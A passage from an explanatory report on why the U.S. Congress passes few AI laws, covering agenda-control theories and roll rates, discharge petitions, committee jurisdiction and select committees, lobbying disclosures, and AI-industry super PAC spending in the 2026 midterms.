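Political scientists test these theories by counting "rolls", bills that pass although most members of a party vote against them. If leaders keep unwelcome bills off the floor, this should almost never happen to the majority party. In *Agenda Setting in the U. S. House*, Shawn Patterson and Thomas Schwartz (2019) call the majority roll rates found by Cox and McCubbins "tiny". Rates can be much higher in state legislatures. In the New Hampshire House, the majority's rate was 4.5 percent under Republicans, 0.9 percent after Democrats won control in the 2012 elections and 20 percent when Republicans returned to power, according to Shor and Kistner.

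Krehbiel objects that a low roll rate might only reflect what members already believe. Members of the same party tend to agree, which may be why they joined it. If Republicans vote together against audits because they think audits are a bad idea, the party's leaders may not have influenced the vote. The majority party also has more than half the seats, so a bill that most of it opposes needs an unusual coalition to pass.

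The audit bill with 300 supporters shows how to tell the two explanations apart. If leaders couldn't block it, somebody would bring it up and it would pass over the objections of 130 majority-party members. Rolls like this should then be fairly common if the House often wants something that most of the majority party doesn't. Rolls are rare, which supports Cox and McCubbins, but only if such disagreements are common. That is hard to check because roll rates leave out bills that never got a vote.

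Changes in legislative rules offer a better test, because the members stay largely the same. Cox, Thad Kousser and McCubbins compared state legislatures before and after such changes. According to Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, a set of graduate students' notes, majority parties suffered fewer rolls when they had agenda controls, although the effects were smaller than one might expect from the theory. *Unpacking Agenda Control in Congress*, a study of how often individual members lose votes, also found that the majority party influences the agenda. After Republicans won the House in 1994, their leaders used that influence much as Democrats had.

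The evidence is weaker on why parties block bills that have majority support. If members give up control to protect the party label, blocking bills should help them win elections, but *Agenda Control and Electoral Success in the U.S. House* found no direct effect on how majority members fared. Leaders might still block bills to avoid conflict within the party, which is reason enough for a Speaker who can lose only two votes.

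Discharge petitions provide more direct evidence, because they bring to the floor bills that leaders had held back. NOTUS reported that the House passed the first Epstein files bill 427 to 1 after a petition forced the issue. Members' opposition can't explain why that bill had been held back, unless it was opposition they were unwilling to show in public. Leaders had protected their members from having to choose by keeping the bill off the floor.

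Discharge petitions used to succeed very rarely. Since 1935 only about 4 percent of 676 petitions had gathered enough signatures, and seven bills had become law this way, according to Brookings Institution figures in Leader's Edge (2026), an insurance trade magazine. But eight petitions had succeeded in the current Congress by late May 2026, Axios reported, and the Star Act and the second Epstein bill bring the total to at least ten. Thomas Massie, the Kentucky Republican who sponsored both Epstein petitions, attributed the successes to the narrow majority. Republicans held 219 seats to the Democrats' 213 in December 2025, so a petition needed only a handful of Republicans to join the Democrats.

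Even bills that got a House vote often didn't become law. Of the eight bills or rule changes that had reached 218 signatures by May, only the first Epstein bill had become law, and several others had passed the House and then stalled in the Senate. Both theories therefore seem partly right. House leaders keep some bills with majority support off the floor, and many of those bills would have trouble in the Senate anyway. A lobbyist who wants to preserve current law needs to stop a bill at only one of several points.

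### How many bills become law?

Most bills on any subject fail. The 118th Congress, which met in 2023 and 2024, enacted 274 laws, fewer than any other since the Civil War, according to Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) reported that House members alone had introduced more than 10,000 bills by October 2024. So fewer than 3 percent of bills became law, even without counting those introduced in the Senate. Some of the laws were minor, including 30 that renamed post offices (Rogers 2025).

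Congress also enacts fewer laws than it once did. The average fell from about 828 per two-year Congress in the 1950s to 355 across the five full Congresses before the 118th. The current Congress is slow too, with 5,260 bills and joint resolutions introduced and 34 public bills becoming law from January through August 2026, according to the Congressional Record. These figures don't give a true success rate, because some of the 34 were introduced in 2025 and some of the 5,260 could still pass. Over the same months, the House passed 291 of its own bills, while the Senate passed 20 House bills.

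Weak House leadership hasn't helped bills with majority support reach the floor. Wallach writes that Republicans in the 118th Congress often voted against their own leaders on procedure, which forced the House to rely on suspension of the rules. Under Johnson the House set a record for failed special rules, according to the Government Affairs Institute's *The Struggles of Speaker Johnson*. Even a Speaker who can't bring up the party's own bills can keep most of the power to leave other bills off the schedule.

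The usual counts of enacted laws leave out bills that Congress folds into larger ones. The Fulcrum included those bills and counted 196 enacted in 2025, while the usual count for that year is 61. An AI safeguard could likewise become law as a few pages of a defense bill, and a search for AI laws by title would miss it.

The failure of several dozen AI bills is therefore weak evidence that Congress neglects AI in particular. Still, states enacted 12 percent of their AI bills in 2025, at least four times the share of all bills that became law in the 118th Congress.

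### Good reasons to wait

Some delay may be sensible, because a legislature that writes detailed rules for a technology it doesn't understand can easily regulate the wrong thing. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, on the assumption that more training meant more capability. Less than a year later OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability by computing for longer when it answered a question. A threshold based on training can miss such gains, though the FRONTIER Act still uses the same number.

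Waiting to regulate also has risks. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can most easily control a technology early on, when it can't yet foresee the harm. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and customers depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Congress's slowness makes it riskier both to regulate too early and to wait too long, because a Congress that takes years to pass a law may also take years to fix its flaws.

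Lawmakers can also reasonably think existing law covers much of the problem. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, and an employer can't escape discrimination law by letting software choose whom to hire. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The next year the agency acted against five companies over deceptive uses of AI or deceptive claims about it, including one that advertised a "robot lawyer".

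This argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Lawsuits do little good after a catastrophe, and ordinary consumer law doesn't require a frontier developer to test a model before releasing it. Uncertainty is a poor reason to delay action on sexual deepfakes, because the victims and the harm are clear. State legislators face the same uncertainty about the technology as members of Congress do, though they may be readier to act because a mistake in one state does less damage than a national one.

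### What to expect from AI bills

| Explanation | What holds up a popular AI bill | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon | The problem, a finished proposal and favorable politics rarely coincide | Laws come soon after an incident or election, on subjects where a draft was ready |
| Baumgartner and Jones | Congress can attend to only a few subjects at once | Years with hardly any AI laws, then several close together |
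| Cox and McCubbins | Leaders keep bills that divide the majority party off the floor | Bills with broad support die without a vote, and a new majority brings up different ones |
| Krehbiel | The 60th senator or the president prefers current law | Strict bills fail in the Senate or face a veto, while weaker ones pass |
| Reasonable caution | Lawmakers don't know which rules would work | Laws on familiar harms come first, and laws on frontier developers come later, perhaps with expiration dates |

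Bills that pass one chamber but are ignored by the other are especially useful for distinguishing these explanations. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it in that Congress. The Senate also passed a bill on sexual deepfakes in January 2026, which was still stalled in the House that November, according to a 2026 CBS News report on Paris Hilton's push for a House vote. The Senate's 60-vote threshold didn't stop either bill, which favors Cox and McCubbins's explanation.

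The new Congress in January 2027 will be another test. Democrats will choose the Speaker and the committee chairs, so if party control was the main obstacle, AI bills that most Democrats support should start getting votes. If Krehbiel is right, many of those bills will pass the House and then stop, because Democrats will still need Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster and Trump can still veto them.

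## Which committees control AI bills, and what does shared control do?

The Democrats who become committee chairs in January 2027 will each control only part of AI policy. House Rule X and Senate Rule XXV list the subjects that belong to each permanent committee, and neither list includes AI. Committees claim jurisdiction over it through older subjects on the lists, such as consumer protection, copyright and scientific research.

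In the House, three committees have the broadest claims:

- Energy and Commerce covers interstate commerce, consumer protection and communications, so most rules for AI companies fall to it. It also covers energy, and its members started 2025 with AI data centers as a top priority, according to Axios' *Key House tech panels take shape* (2025).
- Judiciary covers criminal law, copyright, civil liberties and the courts. It has a subcommittee with artificial intelligence in its name and has held hearings on AI and intellectual property, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a one-page guide to the committees that deal with AI.
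- Science covers federal research agencies and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards.

In the Senate, the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation handles much of what the House divides between its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee covers roughly the same subjects as its House counterpart, and the Rules Committee handles elections, including election deepfakes. Other committees deal with AI in weapons, workplaces and banks.

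Suppose the Model Audit Act requires the Federal Trade Commission to fine any company that skips its audit. In the House, that version would probably go only to the Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill also directs NIST to write the auditors' checklist, the Science Committee would get part of it too, and if it makes lying to an auditor a crime, so would the Judiciary Committee. The House has allowed this practice, called multiple referral, since 1975.

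The Senate refers a bill according to its main subject, so sponsors can sometimes steer it to a particular committee through the remedy they propose. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, helped introduce two AI bills. One would let people sue AI companies over defective products, and it went to Judiciary, where Hawley sits. The other would create a federal program to evaluate powerful models, and it went to Commerce. Neither Hawley nor Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, is on Commerce, and a year later both were still pressing leaders for a vote on the evaluation bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

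### How committees win new subjects

*The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (King 1994) argues that committee jurisdictions change mostly through bill referrals. Earlier research had focused on the written rules, which rarely change. When a member introduces a bill on an unfamiliar subject, the parliamentarian must refer it within a day and usually picks the committee whose existing work is closest. That choice becomes a precedent for later bills on the same subject. The House Education and Labor Committee, for example, had child labor on its written list but acquired juvenile delinquency through referrals.

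Ambitious chairs therefore write bills with the referral in mind. As a former staff director told King, "If you lose with the parliamentarians, you've lost forever." Some committees also employ staff to guard their jurisdiction and look for ways to expand it. Committees seldom take a subject from a rival, so they compete over new subjects or old ones that events have changed.

King sorted 2,534 hearings of the House Commerce Committee, the forerunner of Energy and Commerce, into 221 topics. The hearings ran from 1947 to 1990. Several formal reforms of committee jurisdiction during that period did little more than record territory that committees had already gained. Commerce was the most expansionist committee in the House, though, so other committees probably gained new subjects less often. King later developed the argument in the book *Turf Wars* (1997).

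AI is the kind of subject King had in mind, because it is new and changes older subjects such as copyright and fraud. A committee that receives the first important bills has a good chance of receiving later ones. The Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee share the FRONTIER Act, so neither has yet won sole jurisdiction over rules for frontier developers.

### More hearings and more vetoes

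A committee needs a referral to work on a bill, but it can hold a hearing on almost anything. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner argued in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* that a chair can use hearings that aren't about a particular bill to claim a new subject and to push a reluctant rival committee to act before it loses control.

In 2023 the Senate Commerce and Judiciary committees held hearings on AI at the same time, according to News From The States' *Congress starts trying to figure out how to set AI*. In September 2025 subcommittees of three committees held AI hearings within nine days. A Senate Commerce subcommittee discussed the White House's AI plan on September 10 (Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026)). A House Oversight subcommittee considered the future of AI a week later (House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025)), and a House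 Judiciary subcommittee compared a national AI strategy with California's rules the next day (House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026)).

The closest historical comparison is biotechnology, which also fell under several committees. Sheingate (2006), in *Structure and Opportunity*, studied 30 years of congressional hearings on it and found that committees with broad jurisdictions were more active than those with narrow ones. The size of the effect varied widely, even within a single policy area, so a broad jurisdiction didn't guarantee interest. On that evidence, House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce should be the busiest committees on AI, but their attention will depend on which part of AI is in the news.

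These studies support the view that overlapping committees give a new issue more openings. If the chair of one committee ignores AI, someone worried about it can try another. Overlap may also add vetoes later, when a bill needs several committees to cooperate. Suppose three chairs share jurisdiction over AI, and each independently has an even chance of liking the idea of audits. The chance that at least one likes it enough to hold a hearing is 7 in 8, but the chance that all three do, and will move a bill referred to all of them, is only 1 in 8. Real chairs belong to the same party and tend to agree, so the actual gap would be smaller.

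House leaders can also reduce the number of committees that can block a bill. The Speaker can give the secondary committees a deadline, and the Rules Committee can send a bill to the floor even if those committees haven't finished. Shared control therefore most threatens bills that leaders don't care enough about to help past those committees, as has been the case for most AI bills so far.

Neither Sheingate nor Talbert and colleagues chiefly measured how many laws Congress passed, so their work can't settle whether the extra attention eventually leads to more laws. Other research gives some reason for doubt. Committees advance a smaller share of the bills they receive than they did in the 1980s, and their hearings are less likely to be about legislation, according to an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Do Congressional Committees Still Make Policy*. A chair may now find it easier to get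 credit for questioning an AI executive than for writing an AI bill.

### Ten AI bills in committee

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills in one meeting, according to Govly's *Full Committee Markup of Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026). The committee's top Democrat, Zoe Lofgren of California, praised them in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement*, so they had support from both parties. The table compares five of the ten with five other AI bills.

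| Bill | Subject | Committees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Sexual deepfakes | Senate Commerce; House Energy and Commerce | House committee approved it in April 2025; became law in May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Lawsuits by victims of sexual deepfakes | Senate Judiciary | Passed the Senate in January 2026; no House vote by November |
| SANDBOX Act | Waivers of federal rules for companies testing AI | Senate Commerce | Introduced in September 2025 |
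| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal evaluation of powerful models | Senate Commerce | Sponsors still seeking a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Duties for frontier developers | House Energy and Commerce; House Science | Introduced in July 2026; pending in Energy and Commerce |
| CREATE AI Act | Computing power and data for researchers | House Science | Committee approved it on June 25, 2026 |
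| NSF AI Education Act | AI training and education | House Science | Committee approved it on June 25, 2026 |
| LIFT AI Act | AI literacy in schools | House Science | Committee approved it on June 25, 2026 |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Reporting flaws in AI systems | House Science | Committee approved it on June 25, 2026 |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Deceptive uses of AI | House Science | Committee approved it on June 25, 2026 |

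Bills on research and education got through committee more easily than bills that would regulate frontier developers. That could be because the Science Committee handled them without Energy and Commerce, or because few companies object to research money. Ten bills are too few to tell which. But the Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to a single committee and still stalled, which suggests that multiple referral isn't the main obstacle.

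A bill can also run out of time after a committee approves it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the CREATE AI Act in the last Congress, according to the Office of Senator Heinrich's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation*. The bill didn't become law before that Congress ended, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it.

A committee chair can't be sure that even his own bill will succeed. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs Senate Commerce, wrote the SANDBOX Act and had the technology industry's support. In October 2025 it wasn't clear whether he could win over senators worried about AI's harms, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). By September 2026 Cruz was also working on an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the majority leader, who decides what reaches the Senate floor.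 Cruz's committee was likely to receive the bill, and people who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027.

### Working around the committees

In May 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began meeting with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich about a comprehensive AI bill. Rounds said the group was "not taking ownership", according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation* (2023). Schumer expected every committee to contribute in its own policy area and predicted in July that a package would come within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*.

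The group then ran the AI Insight Forums, a series of private meetings open to all senators. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Google's Sundar Pichai came to the first, in September. Fortune (2024) reported that when Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI, everyone in the room raised a hand. That question was easy to agree on, like the poll questions about guardrails. Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* reported that many observers complained that chief executives dominated the guest list.

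In May 2024 the four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap instead of a bill. They wrote that AI didn't fall neatly to any single committee and that they had aimed to complement the committees. The forums had taught senators about AI, but committee chairs kept their control over bills and could ignore the group's recommendations. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law before its term ended that winter.

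In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, appointed a 24-member House task force on AI, led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, according to FedScoop. Its report that December said it was "unreasonable" to expect immediate action from Congress on AI, and recommended a flexible approach divided by sector (Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*). Under that approach, the agency that approves medical devices would also handle AI in those devices. This uses the knowledge agencies already have, but it also keeps AI divided among the committees that oversee those agencies.

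In April 2026, sixteen months after the task force's report, Lieu and Obernolte combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals into one bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). Many of the proposals were based on the report's recommendations. A bill that broad falls under the jurisdiction of many committees, so its sponsors still needed those committees' cooperation, which the task force had no power to compel.

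Obernolte also needed the chair's support for the draft that he and Trahan released that June, even though he had led the task force, chaired a Science subcommittee and had a partner from the other party. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would look to Energy and Commerce and its chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, for AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

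Democrats had a rival group, a commission on AI that Jeffries had set up under Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee. The commission refused to back the draft, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment," Roll Call reported, and promised Jeffries its own framework by the end of the year. Jeffries had also given seats on the commission to Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI and Innovation*). Top Democrats on committees usually become chairs when their party wins the House, so the commission may have an easier time with the committees than the task force did.

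### Would a select committee help?

A chamber creates a select committee for a particular subject, usually for a limited time. Several Democrats proposed one for AI in the fall of 2026, after warnings from AI researchers made headlines. Solender reported that in September Lieu was privately urging Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan one in the House if their party won the chamber. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted one in the Senate, with leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.

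Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call later that month, arguing that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep pace with AI (Keith (2026), *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a November letter to the two candidates for majority leader, John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested that a select committee could "complement the work of our other relevant committees" while focusing constantly on AI (Hickenlooper (2026)). Luján and Hickenlooper both sit on Senate Commerce, but neither is its top Democrat, so either might gain influence from a new committee.

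Senate Democrats hadn't agreed on a select committee on AI by late November and were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for majority leader, proposed a joint committee of members from both chambers and a stronger role for existing committees (Giella (2026), *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also favored a joint committee, to deal with the danger of AI systems that automate AI research.

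When Obernolte pushed for a House select committee on AI in February 2025, some existing committees suspected a plan to "steal their jurisdiction away", he told Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025), though he denied any such aim. Existing committees also have a practical reason to object. Members of Energy and Commerce have experienced staff and know the agencies that would enforce an AI law, while a new committee would have to build that knowledge as AI kept changing.

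Most select committees can hold hearings and make recommendations but can't send bills to the floor. A select committee on AI with those limits would give supporters of safeguards another place to make their case, but existing committees could still block their bills. House Democrats created such a committee on energy independence and global warming in 2007. According to Lewallen's *Congressional Attention and Opportunity Structures* (2018), it held more hearings on climate change over the next four years than any other committee and called different witnesses. Its chair, Ed Markey, wrote a major climate bill with Henry Waxman that the House narrowly passed in 2009, but the bill came out of Energy and Commerce, where Markey also led a subcommittee. The Senate never voted on it, and Republicans closed the select committee when they took the House in 2011.

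The House select committee on China, created in 2023, has achieved more. In March 2024 its chair, Mike Gallagher, and its top Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Energy and Commerce approved it 50 to 0 two days later, and it became law that April as part of a foreign aid package. The select committee had built agreement between the parties, but it still needed a willing standing committee and a must-pass bill. It has also taken up AI, holding a hearing in June 2025 on why the United States must lead in the technology (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025)).

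Congress can give a select committee more power when leaders want a result. In 2002 President George W. Bush asked for a Department of Homeland Security, a proposal that fell under the jurisdiction of about a dozen House committees. The House let each committee send recommendations by a deadline, then had a nine-member select committee assemble the final bill. The bill passed the House that July and became law in November. The same process would help an AI bill far more than another series of hearings, but in 2002 it depended on a president and a Speaker who both wanted the bill.

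A single strong committee for AI could also hurt people who want safeguards. If its members sided with the AI companies, supporters of audits would have fewer places to seek help. Critics of nuclear power, for example, made progress partly by bypassing the joint committee that promoted it.

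## What does the evidence show about lobbying and campaign money?

A committee chair deciding whether to take up an audit bill will hear about it mainly from companies. For *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centers and self-driving vehicles. In 2025, 3,570 lobbyists reported such work. They made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. The number of clients rose over the same period from just over 300 to more than 1,000. Because many lobbyists have several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 82 percent of the pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest.

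The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, had the most AI lobbyists, 91. Microsoft had 63 and Meta 55, while Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, had 45 each. But Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51, and associations of hospitals and drug companies also ranked high. Such clients may care more about how they can use AI than about safety tests for frontier models. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in the year also counts the same as one who worked on nothing else.

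AI looks like a smaller part of the lobbying business when measured by revenue. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Firms reported about $2.8 billion in fees for all subjects that year, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, so AI accounted for less than 5 percent of the total. Neither figure includes lobbying by companies' own employees.

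The table shows how much the main technology companies spent on federal lobbying on all subjects, in millions of dollars. Most of the 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* and Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). The 2026 figures for the last three companies come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

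| Company | All of 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 17.9 | 4.4 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.2 |

OpenAI and Anthropic still spend much less on lobbying than the largest companies, but their budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic's rose more than 330 percent in 2025, and it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Meta's spending was flat at $5.9 million from July to September, still the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

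Lobbying totals differ between sources. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million from July to September, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the spring, while the table gives about $4.4 million. One possible reason is that POGO counted payments to outside firms twice, since a company's own total is supposed to include them. POGO's growth rate is probably more reliable than its dollar total.

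### What lobbyists don't have to disclose

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbyists file quarterly reports that name the client, the lobbyists, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the subjects and often the bills they worked on. Each report also gives a total dollar amount.

The law doesn't require companies to say which side they took. One company could lobby for the Model Audit Act and another against it, and their reports would look the same. The reports also don't break spending down by bill. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter lobbying on export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards and other subjects, and it might have spent most of that on any one of them.

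Lobbyists also don't have to name the members or staff they met. A former official who advises a company on strategy but spends less than 20 percent of her time lobbying for it usually doesn't have to register. The law also doesn't cover advertising that urges voters to call their senators. The reports therefore understate how much companies do to influence Congress. Their totals also make the share of that work concerning AI look larger than it is.

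### Does lobbying change what Congress does?

Political scientists have studied lobbying for decades but still find its effects hard to measure. In the presentation *Behind closed doors*, University of Vermont political scientist Garlick (2026) linked lobbying to important outcomes, such as higher health care costs, but noted that "we know little" about how lobbying influences legislation.

The largest study of who wins lobbying disputes is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech. They asked a random sample of lobbyists about a recent issue each, which gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified the sides in each dispute, and followed the issues for four years.

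On about 60 percent of the issues, policy hadn't changed after four years. Where it had changed, the change was usually large. Money was a weak predictor of who won, and the side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time. Having senior government officials as allies mattered much more. Money was a weak predictor partly because each side usually included both rich and poor groups, so one side seldom had all the money. Another explanation in the study is that current policy already reflects past victories by wealthy interests, who therefore often need only to prevent change.

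These results don't show that lobbying is useless. Companies tend to spend most when they fear losing, so heavy spending could coincide with defeat even if it helped. The sample also includes only issues that lobbyists were already working on, so it misses proposals that nobody in Congress dared to raise.

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their aim is to change minds. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists are giving these allies free labor. A congresswoman who favors audits may have one aide for all of technology policy. A company that also favors them can send her draft text, answers to likely objections and a list of undecided members, so she gets more done on audits than she could alone.

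On this theory, lobbying may not change any votes, but it affects which bills have a finished draft and an energetic sponsor. A member who opposes AI rules can get the same help from other companies. Because companies and trade groups account for more than four-fifths of the lobbying on AI, members who agree with them should usually get more help than members who agree with a union.

Campaign donations seem to help people get meetings with senior congressional officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local supporters, who had all donated to campaigns. The group randomly varied whether its request described them as donors or only as constituents. Senior officials, including members of Congress and their chiefs of staff, made themselves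 available three to four times as often when the request mentioned donations.

Kalla and Broockman assigned the wording at random, so it must have caused the difference. But they measured access, not legislation, and worked with one group on one bill. If the effect carries over to AI, a donor who opposes audits would get a meeting more easily than a constituent who wants them, though the meeting might not change what the member does.

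High spending on lobbying is poor evidence that it works, because companies may have good reason to lobby even if it rarely succeeds. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang studied energy bills in the 2007–2008 Congress. She estimated that lobbying changed a proposal's chance of passing only very slightly, but that the average return on the money was over 130 percent because the proposals were worth so much. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), so they can easily afford to spend a few million dollars a year on a small chance of success.

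Research on AI lobbying is still thin. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and 13 described advocacy, which includes lobbying. The interviews suggest how companies might shape policy, but 17 people's views can't establish how often companies succeed.

### Leading the Future and Public First

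People with a financial stake in AI also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on money in politics, counted more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors had given to super PACs and to nonprofits that can keep their donors secret.

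The largest network is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national AI standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it go to elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

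AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures Sataua took from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate.

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, one of the laws that the FRONTIER Act would override, ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, by Sataua's slightly higher count. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The side that wanted more regulation outspent its opponents almost two to one and still lost, so the race is a poor example of money deciding an election.

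The table lists some of the competitive races in which either network spent money. The sums and results come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | November result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centers: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
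| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
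| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Democrats won all six races with a Democratic candidate, regardless of which network was spending. They also took both chambers of Congress that year, so party explains these results at least as well as AI money does. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger over data centers with helping the Democrats. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline".

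Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) wrote that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC gives modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards allies and inflates its success rate. The committee won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its overall win rate of more than 90 percent is therefore weak evidence of influence over voters.

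Such a fund may be meant to frighten members rather than to win any particular race. In 2024 the crypto committee took credit for the defeat of Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who favored strict regulation of crypto. It needed only a few such examples to make other members cautious. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning, but he won. White concluded that lawmakers now have less reason to be afraid. They probably have less reason to fear the AI networks too, since those networks copied the strategy.

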